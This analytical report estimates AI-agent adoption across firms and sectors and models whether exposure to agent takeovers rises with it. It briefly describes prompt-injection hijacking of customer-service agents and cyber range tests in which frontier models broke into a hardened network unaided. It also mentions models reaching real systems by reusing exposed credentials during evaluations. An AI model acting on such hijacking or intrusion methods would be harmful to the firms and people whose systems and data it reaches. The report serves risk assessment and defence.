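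| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms that used any AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% | To 3 May 2026 |
| Kharazian | Ramp customers that paid for AI | 56.8% | October 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at large organisations that are scaling agents | 40% | May–June 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at smaller organisations that are scaling agents | 22% | May–June 2026 |
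| Robbes and colleagues | GitHub projects with traces of a coding agent | 22–29% | February 2026 |
| Yu, Fleming and colleagues | S&P 500 firms with AI in production or deeply integrated | 21% | 2025 |

Only the McKinsey and GitHub figures are about agents. Benaich (2026), an investor, compares the McKinsey, Ramp and Census figures in *AI adoption in 2026* and warns that they can't be averaged into one adoption rate.

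### Counting firms and counting workers

A firm-weighted rate counts every firm once. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The two rates can differ widely in the United States, where firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but provide 56.2% of employment (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). If all of those firms used AI and no others did, the firm-weighted rate would be 0.9% and the employment-weighted rate 56.2%.

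The real gap is smaller because many small firms use AI too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Weighting still doesn't explain the highest estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed business executives in November 2025 and put AI use at 78%, also weighted by employment. Allen suggests several reasons for the difference. Executives may know more than whoever fills in the Census form, where 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know. They may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use. The executives' figure falls to 54% for large language models, which today's business agents run on.

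In a third survey in Allen's comparison, about 41% of workers said they had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

Firm-weighted figures are the right ones for counting how many firms an attacker could target. Employment-weighted figures probably give a better idea of how much data and money those firms hold.

### The official American series

The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. In the same months, 20–23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. TechInformed reports that a July working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts actual use at just over 21% in the second quarter. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the Census survey up to 9 August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI.

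The series effectively starts in November 2025, when the bureau changed its question from asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI use in any business function. The last reading on the old wording was about 10%, according to Yu, Fleming and colleagues, and the first readings on the new wording were close to 18%. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to nearly double within weeks. Manufacturing's rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, when the question changed.

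Allen calculates that adoption under the old wording grew 68% in the year to September 2025, a rise of only 3.9 percentage points from a low base. Under the new wording, the increase between December and May came from firms with at least 20 employees, and the bureau found no significant change among smaller ones.

Firms' forecasts of AI use have become more accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecast in late 2025 was slightly too low.

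### Large organisations are scaling agents

McKinsey's survey is the best public source on agents specifically. It defines them as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, which is close to this report's definition. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share of respondents who reported scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. At smaller organisations, it stayed at about 22%.

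The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27% in a year when the share scaling agents rose by 13 points. Most of that growth therefore came from organisations that had already been trying agents out. A yes-or-no measure of adoption would have risen by only 3 points.

The figures come from 595 people at large organisations and 1,035 at smaller ones. In a random sample, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the rise. But McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample of firms worldwide. Each also decides what "scaling" means, so a bank that gives an agent to 50,000 employees counts the same as a manufacturer that extends one from two teams to five.

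Scaling in any particular function is much less common. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all the survey's respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. At large organisations, 31% were scaling coding agents, the type with the widest technical access.

About one in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, although 60% expected to invest more in the coming year.

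### Who pays, and which vendors they pay

Payment records don't rely on survey respondents, who may guess or exaggerate. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for AI, up 1 percentage point from the previous month. The sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all of them chose to use an expense-management platform, so the rate is probably well above the national one.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features built into other software. The second omission is a serious problem for counting agents, because a firm that switches on an invoice agent inside software it already subscribes to, such as Microsoft's Business Central, may never appear as a customer of an AI company.

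In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share rose 2.2 points in a month. Since only 56.8% paid any AI provider, at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, or about half of all paying firms. A failure at either company would affect a large part of the sample, and paying for both protects a firm only if it can switch its work from one to the other.

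Firms that pay for AI differ enormously in how much of it they buy:

- The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month.
- Firms in the top 10% spend $801.
- Firms in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200, about 625 times as much as the median firm.

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. Spending doesn't measure how much access agents have to a firm's systems, since a firm could spend heavily on an agent that can only read public documents.

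Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. The share from customer success and support teams rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks these teams may be running customer-service chatbots. If those chatbots can look up accounts or issue refunds, anyone who writes to them could try to trigger those actions through prompt injection.

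### Coding agents on GitHub

Coding agents often leave evidence in the projects they work on, such as a file of instructions for the agent or a line naming the agent as co-author of a change. Robbes and colleagues looked for it in 128,018 GitHub projects up to February 2026. They found agent files, or references to them, in 15,467 projects, and changes marked as involving an agent in another 12,951. Together, these projects make up 22.2% of the sample.

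Some users switch the markings off. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had marked changes, so Robbes and colleagues assumed that the markings missed a similar share of the other projects. This raised the estimate to 28.7%, which they call a very rough approximation.

The count is cumulative, so it includes projects that tried an agent once in early 2025 and then stopped. Of the projects with visible agent files, 34.6% had no changes marked as agent-assisted, while 18.8% had used agents for more than a fifth of their changes since adoption. Many of the projects belong to individuals or volunteers, but agent files or references to them were more common in open-source projects from leading organisations (17.2%) than in all projects (12.1%).

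A few products dominate here as well. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot account for more than half of the adoptions that Robbes and colleagues recorded, and the top five tools account for more than 80%. About a third of adopting projects use more than one tool.

### What companies tell their shareholders

American law prohibits listed companies from making materially false statements in their annual reports, so those reports are a useful check on survey answers. Yu, Fleming and colleagues extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI from the S&P 500 companies' reports and had GPT-5-mini score each company from 1 to 5. A company scores 4 if it uses AI in production and expects financial results from it, and 5 if AI is central to its strategy and operations.

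In 2025, 10% of companies scored 4 and 11% scored 5, the top score. Together they made up 21% of companies, up from 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies with the top score were technology companies, which implies that only about 4% of the remaining companies reached it.

The score mixes using AI with selling it. Meta gets a 5 partly because its public products use AI throughout, which is weak evidence of how many agents have access to its payroll. The study also misses any use of AI that a company doesn't consider important enough to tell investors about, which could easily include an agent that processes its bills.

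### How much work agents do unattended

No reliable series tracks how many agents firms run, what those agents can change or how long they work before a person looks.

Nudge Security's median of seven agents, among customers that have any, and the write-access figures in the survey that Netskope distributes are each a single measurement from one vendor. The write-access figures also rely on what respondents believe their agents can do.

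*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring autonomy. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Among those who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

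According to the interviews, the numbers are so low because teams struggled to make agents reliable and therefore restricted them. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigates technical incidents and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. These designs limit what an agent can complete on its own much more than what it can read. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

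Pan and colleagues recruited many of their participants through professional networks and conferences, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The results are also a year old, and Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer approval requests the default for its coding agent on several plans.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of the tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. If agents worked unattended around the clock, Sunday's share of AI use would be about 14%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

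The data are better evidence that people start agents than that they supervise them. An employee could launch an agent on Tuesday morning and not check it until the afternoon, and all of its tokens would still fall on a weekday. An invoice agent may also run unattended and still do little on Sundays, because suppliers send few invoices then. Sunday use may also have grown even as its share fell. If total use doubled over the period, Sunday use would have risen by about 29%.

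### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the remaining firms turn out to be reluctant or unsuited. Forecasters usually describe this path with a logistic curve:

adoption at time *t* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The ceiling, *L*, is the share of firms that will eventually adopt. The midpoint, *t*₀, is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The growth rate, *k*, sets how steep the curve is. Adoption takes about 4.4/*k* years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

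*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) fits this curve to McKinsey's figures for any use of AI from 2017 to 2025 and gets a growth rate of 0.25. At that rate, adoption takes almost 18 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The paper assumes a rate of 0.85 for agents in the San Francisco Bay Area, which shortens the rise to about five years.

The 0.25 is a weak estimate. The fitted curve accounts for 70% of the variation in nine yearly points (R² = 0.70). A logistic curve can only rise, but McKinsey's figure fluctuated between 50% and 58% from 2019 to 2023 before climbing to 88% in 2025. McKinsey also changed its definition of AI use more than once.

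Gupta and Kumar chose 0.85 because it lies between 0.25 and a rate of about 2.1; they did not estimate it from adoption data. They derived the 2.1 rate from a forecast by the research company Gartner, which expected agents to be in 40% of enterprise applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. That forecast counts applications that contain an agent, and a firm can own such an application without ever switching the agent on.

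The choice of growth rate strongly affects the forecast. Gupta and Kumar forecast which occupations agents might displace, and tested their result with different growth rates. With a rate of 0.40, 2.5% of the Bay Area occupations they studied passed their threshold for moderate risk by 2027, compared with 87.3% with a rate of 1.20.

### Why early figures can't reveal the ceiling

McKinsey's two readings for large organisations, 27% and 40%, can't determine the curve, because it has three unknowns. For any ceiling above 40%, some growth rate and midpoint will fit both readings exactly.

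| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate that fits | Forecast for 2028 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.23 | 49% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 60% | 68% |
| 100% | 0.59 | 68% | 88% |

The data give no reason to prefer one row to another. The row with the fastest growth rate has the lowest forecast, because a curve that soon flattens must have been steep to rise from 27% to 40% in a year.

More data from the early years wouldn't help much in estimating the ceiling on adoption. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exponential, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces nearly the same numbers as a low ceiling with an early one. The curves diverge only once growth starts to slow, and by then much of the adoption has already happened.

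A slowdown can also wrongly suggest that adoption is near its ceiling. An early version of the GitHub study found hints that adoption was levelling off in the autumn of 2025, but it rose sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues link the rise to more capable models released in late 2025. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian described adoption as decelerating in August 2026, but the October increase was larger than September's.

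Better models can raise the ceiling on adoption by making agents useful to firms that previously had no reason to buy one. The flat 22% for smaller organisations might therefore be a ceiling or only a pause.

### Finance

Finance is one of the fastest adopters of AI. The Census Bureau estimated that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms were using AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. About 39% of finance and insurance firms expected to be using it within six months. In Ramp's data, only the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has a higher adoption rate. In Allen's comparison, 63% of finance workers said they used generative AI at work.

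In Pan and colleagues' survey, among deployed agents whose builders named a field, 44% were used in finance and banking, though an agent could belong to several fields.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, 75% of firms said they were using AI. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents, so its figures are useful as a baseline.

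### Health care

Health care is behind finance in AI adoption. Using Ramp's payment data, the St. Louis Fed ranks it below manufacturing and retail but above construction, hotels and restaurants. Part of the gap comes from how statisticians classify firms. Allen notes that drug makers count as manufacturers and life-science research companies as professional services, which leaves hospitals, clinics and care providers in the health care category.

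Hospitals were nevertheless quick to adopt an older kind of AI. The US health department found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These programs estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse, but don't take actions through tools.

The health care agents that Pan and colleagues encountered do paperwork. One prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The agent needs to read medical records, and an error could delay a patient's treatment.

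Coding agents may be spreading in health care too. In McKinsey's survey, health care respondents were among the most likely to say their organisation had built software with coding agents instead of buying it. Only 47 of them answered that question, so the ranking could easily change.

### Energy and industrial control

No reliable series shows how many energy companies use agents. McKinsey's survey combines energy with materials, so an electricity grid operator is grouped with a mining company. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* cites national Census results showing that industries that involve physical work, including transportation and construction, lag behind finance and the other knowledge-intensive sectors in AI use.

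Energy companies also run industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as valves, pumps and turbines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and other national agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in these systems. The agencies advise operators not to let language models make safety decisions, to keep people responsible for the equipment, and to have a way to keep it running safely if the AI fails. They also prefer that the control network send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection into that network.

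An operator that follows this advice could still have an agent study sensor readings and suggest when a pump needs maintenance. An attacker who took over that agent could mislead engineers but couldn't open a valve. The guidance is voluntary, and no published figures show how many operators follow it.

### Government

Most of these series exclude government. The Census survey and Ramp's index cover businesses, and only about 70 to 80 of McKinsey's respondents worked in the public and social sectors combined.

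American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the inventories of selected agencies and found that uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, a nearly ninefold increase from a small base. But the inventories count projects regardless of their size or how much access they have to agency systems.

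### Is diffusion slow where safety matters?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas because mistakes there can do serious harm, regulators demand evidence, and organisations need time to learn where a system fails. If they are right, the most dangerous takeovers will remain rare for years, because few agents will control anything dangerous.

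Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns particular tasks, so finance can be both heavily regulated and quick to adopt AI without contradicting it. A bank can use AI in hundreds of ways without letting it approve a mortgage. The British figure of 2% for fully autonomous uses fits their argument, as do the restricted agents that Pan and colleagues describe, whose developers gave up some capability to keep control.

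Some of the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. McKinsey's figure of 3% scaling agents in manufacturing is a share of all respondents, including those at banks and law firms, which have no factories. Industries with a lot of physical work also adopt AI slowly, whether or not they are dangerous. Hotels and restaurants rank below health care in Ramp's data, and fear of fatal errors is surely not the reason. An electricity company may have few agents because much of its work takes place outdoors.

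Slow adoption may not last. Yu, Fleming and colleagues cite economic models by Acemoglu and Lensman in which firms adopt a risky technology gradually so that they can learn from early failures. In these models, firms become more optimistic as time passes without a disaster, and adoption speeds up.

On balance, the claim holds for agents that control equipment or make high-stakes decisions alone, at least through 2025, but not for the organisations that run essential services. These organisations are adopting AI in their offices, some of them quickly, and an incident in office systems can stop the service.

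### When office systems stop an essential service

In May 2021, criminals deployed ransomware on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. They got in with the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login check. Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached the computers that run the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down because it feared the attack might spread. Fuel didn't start moving again for five days, and petrol stations in several states ran out.

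The attack did not involve an AI agent, and taking over an agent with access to one mailbox would hardly have had the same effect. But an agent with broad permissions on the business network could give an attacker much the same initial access as that old account. A survey of AI in pipeline controls would miss such an agent, and a general adoption survey would only count the company as one more using AI in finance or IT.

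## Whether exposure rises in step with adoption

People who worry about harm from AI tend to assume one of two models of risk. In the deployment model, harm grows in step with organisations' adoption of AI. In the threshold model, harm begins once attackers are capable enough to make a kind of attack practical, however few firms use AI.

If the deployment model is right, a hospital that has never bought an agent is safe for now, and adopting slowly will keep it safer. Under the threshold model, the same hospital could be in danger next month because criminals have obtained a better AI model, however slowly the hospital adopts agents.

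Losses from agent takeovers depend on both adoption and attackers' ability. The threshold model alone can't explain these losses, because attackers can only take over agents that firms have. Attackers' ability then affects how often they succeed against those agents.

### Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the deployment model, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, not development. They think a more capable AI model changes little until companies build products with it and organisations change how they work, which they expect to take decades. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

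In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs, so it does not imply that AI-assisted attacks will also spread slowly. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They say this was always their position, and the 2025 essay did treat misuse separately, but its sentence about deployment was broad enough to mislead readers. That sentence is compatible with the 2026 essay if an attacker who runs an AI model counts as deploying it.

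Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about defence because of how earlier tools turned out. For years, automated programs that anyone can download have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. The early internet was a rougher transition, in which 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

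Their essay responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. He argues that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee, so experience with earlier technologies is a poor guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions but little evidence about the technology they are adopting. Its main example is biological weapons. AI would only have to lower the skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and a single success could be catastrophic regardless of what share of firms use AI.

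Kapoor and Narayanan don't treat slow adoption as protection against misuse, so that reply works only against people who do. The pathogen example also fits business agents poorly. One pathogen could kill millions of people, whereas one hijacked invoice agent usually costs one firm money, so total losses depend heavily on how many such agents there are.

The main disagreement is over whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Defenders have to avoid breaking live systems and causing outages, whereas attackers may not care. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives some support to this view. Half of the breached organisations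 IBM studied used AI agents to hunt for and respond to threats, but only 18% used them to find and manage vulnerabilities.

### An invented year

The deployment model can be written as a multiplication:

exposure = adopting firms × agents per firm × loss per takeover × yearly chance of takeover per agent

In this invented example, firms add agents quickly and give them more access, but also get better at protecting them.

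| | Start of year | Change | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms | 1,000 | +10% | 1,100 |
| Agents per firm | 10 | +100% | 20 |
| Loss per takeover | $100,000 | +30% | $130,000 |
| Yearly chance of takeover per agent | 1% | −40% | 0.6% |
| **Exposure** | **$10 million** | **+72%** | **$17.2 million** |

Exposure rises about 72% (1.1 × 2 × 1.3 × 0.6 ≈ 1.72), while adoption rises only 10%. Each agent is 40% less likely to be taken over, but the number of agents grows from 10,000 to 22,000, so the expected number of takeovers still rises from 100 to 132. To keep exposure at $10 million, firms would have had to cut the chance of a takeover per agent by 65%.

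Exposure can also fall while adoption grows. If the number of adopting firms doubled in a year, each firm's chance of a takeover fell by 60% and nothing else changed, exposure would fall by 20%.

In the invented year, as in McKinsey's results for large organisations, depth of use grew faster than adoption. There are no reliable public figures for the chance of a takeover or the loss from one, so the formula can be used to work out the effect of a change but not a real total.

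### Where the multiplication fails

Agents in the same firm overlap. If each has an independent 1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that at least one of a firm's *n* agents is taken over that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Agents in the firm | Expected takeovers per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% |

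The formula uses the expected number of takeovers, which doubles when the number of agents doubles. That is the right measure if each takeover does separate damage. But if the first intruder of the year takes everything worth taking, a second does little more damage, and the chance of at least one takeover is the better measure.

For most firms this makes little difference yet. If each firm in the invented year could suffer only one loss, exposure would rise by 70% instead of 72%. If the firms had also started with 100 agents each and ended with 200, it would rise by 58%. Nudge Security's median customer with any agents had seven, so for a typical firm, doubling the number of agents still nearly doubles the chance of a takeover.

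It is optimistic to treat the risks from each of a firm's agents as independent, because the agents often run on the same AI model and log in through the same system. A failure in either could expose them all, just as a failure at a shared supplier can expose all its customers.

Losses level off too, once the important systems are within reach. In the invented firm with 20 systems, the team's agent could reach 14. If other agents could each reach 14 systems chosen at random, an attacker who controlled two agents would reach about 18 on average, one who controlled three would reach between 19 and 20, and a fourth agent would add almost nothing. Losses can still grow when no more systems come within reach, for instance if the firm lets an agent that reads the accounts start paying bills.

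Another difficulty is that the terms of the formula affect one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, points out that an agent's attack surface grows as it gets more tools and draws on more outside data. Connecting an assistant to email, for example, raises both the loss from a takeover, because the assistant can leak more data, and the chance of one, because it starts reading messages from strangers.

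The formula also works only if the loss per takeover is averaged over agents, not firms. Suppose one firm has a single agent and would lose $10,000 in a takeover, while another has 99 agents and would lose $1 million in each takeover. The average firm has 50 agents and a loss of $505,000 per takeover. If each agent has a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, the formula puts the two firms' combined exposure at $505,000 a year. The correct figure is $990,100, because almost all the agents are in the firm with the larger losses. This error could be large in practice, because AI spending is concentrated in Ramp's data.

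### What bends the curve

A software vendor can add an agent to a product that thousands of firms already use and turn it on in an update. Those firms skip the budgeting, pilots and reviews that make adoption gradual, so the number of agents jumps. The new agents may not appear in payment records, and whoever answers the next survey may not know about them. Exposure can therefore rise while measured adoption stays flat. How much it rises depends on what the agents are allowed to do by default.

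The size of early adopters has the opposite effect if large firms adopt first, because each later adopter then adds less exposure. For example, 100 large firms might each add $100,000 a year to exposure when they adopt agents, while 900 small firms each add $5,000. Once the large firms have adopted, adoption is only 10% but exposure is already $10 million a year. When the small firms follow, adoption grows tenfold but exposure grows by just 45%, to $14.5 million a year.

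Late adopters may have weaker security, which would make exposure rise faster in the later stages of adoption. If the small firms in this example were three times as likely to suffer a takeover as the $5,000 figure assumes, they would add $13.5 million instead of $4.5 million, which is more than the large firms add. The schools and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about would probably be in this group. A small firm that buys a well-restricted agent from a careful vendor might still be safer than a large one that builds its own.

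Firms also learn from experience, but they would have to learn very fast for exposure to fall. The chance of a takeover per agent would have to more than halve each time the number of agents doubles. If it dropped by only 20%, exposure would still grow by 60% with each doubling.

There is little evidence so far that organisations are learning to secure AI as they adopt it. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) found that 97% of the organisations with such breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. A year later the figure was 92%. Both figures cover only organisations that had an AI breach, so they probably underrepresent firms with good controls. In IBM's 2026 study, 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. More than half planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, but such plans are not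 always funded. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which covers a 2026 report by the networking company Cisco, describes firms giving agents authority over databases and code despite limited readiness. If that is typical, a new agent is most dangerous in its first months.

Adoption also gives attackers more reason to learn how to hijack agents. A criminal gains little from working this out when few firms have agents, but once many firms run similar ones, the same method can be used against many of them. The chance that any given agent is hijacked would then rise with adoption, so exposure would grow faster than the number of agents.

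### What stronger attackers change

Recent evidence on attackers' ability comes from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest range without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no weak path deliberately left for models to find.

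| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards that limit the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. At a real company, somebody might notice an intruder during those 15 hours. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that it can reliably beat this network, but the runs don't show whether it would beat the networks of 12 different companies.

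The institute also didn't test whether the models could take over a business agent. But an intruder inside a firm's network can search for the credentials the firm's agents use. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Better attackers therefore very likely raise the chance of a takeover, though the range result doesn't show by how much.

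In the formula, a higher chance of takeover raises exposure by the same factor at every level of adoption. In the table below, the loss is still a hypothetical $100,000 per takeover, and stronger attackers are assumed to triple the chance of takeover.

| Agents in use across all firms | Exposure at a 1% chance | Exposure at a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $30 million |
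| 20,000 | $20 million | $60 million |
| 40,000 | $40 million | $120 million |

With 20,000 agents in use, exposure could rise from $20 million to $60 million in a year even if no firm added agents. If firms responded by halving their agents, they would still face $30 million, more than they started with. A firm with no agents has zero exposure in this table, but the same attackers can break into its other systems. The NCSC therefore warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to the range result, that AI progress changes the risk for all organisations.

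OpenAI has a formal capability threshold of this kind, its "Critical" level for cyber security. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The definition doesn't depend on how many firms use AI. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and the institute considers its results consistent with the rating for both Astra models.

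Capability still seems to have grown in several stages. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a small and weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute reported that the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

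AI models' cyber capability is growing fast compared with business adoption of agents. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task AI models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would increase almost sixfold in a year, whereas the share of large organisations scaling agents grew about one and a half times over roughly a year. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more takeovers, but if the chance of a takeover follows attackers' ability even loosely, its growth could easily outweigh that of adoption in the formula.

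### Attackers have an adoption curve too

A laboratory can have a model with a new attack capability months before criminals do. Criminals may have to wait for a model whose safeguards they can get around, or for one they can download and run themselves. According to the AI Security Institute, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its 2025 cyber evaluations, and the gap had since narrowed. Each criminal group then has to learn to use the new model, so attacks on firms may rise gradually even if the capability appeared suddenly in the laboratory.

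British officials' statements in the autumn of 2026 fit this pattern. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and ARTEX was the framework receiving most attention.

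These statements don't necessarily conflict, since attackers can use AI more without exploiting the newly discovered flaws. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In its own casework, the security company Sophos (2026) similarly found that AI helped attackers and defenders carry out familiar operations faster, but it found limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

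So far, attackers' use of AI seems to have increased the number of attempts more than it has enabled new kinds of attack. More attempts would still raise the yearly chance of a takeover.

### What the big breach reports count

If exposure rose with adoption, the increase should eventually appear in breach statistics. The largest collection is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 DBIR* (2026) examines more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, the most in any edition. The cases come from contributing organisations, so the record total doesn't show that breaches became more common.

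Verizon's summary, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, which put flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60%, which implies a previous figure of about 30%. Both results matter for agents, which depend on suppliers and on software that needs patching. But the summary gives no count of breaches that came through a victim's own agent, and its 2025 data predate the strongest current models.

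Verizon said that AI helps attackers exploit known flaws faster, but its 31% covers every breach that began with a software flaw, including those where the attacker used no AI. News reports soon misstated the figure. A Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), called these breaches "AI-related", and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reported AI-assisted exploitation in 31% of breaches.

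IBM comes closer to measuring attacks on victims' own AI. In its 2025 study, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the figure above 20%. This increase of at least 54% is close to the 48% growth in the share of large organisations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey, but the similarity does not prove that risk rises in step with adoption.

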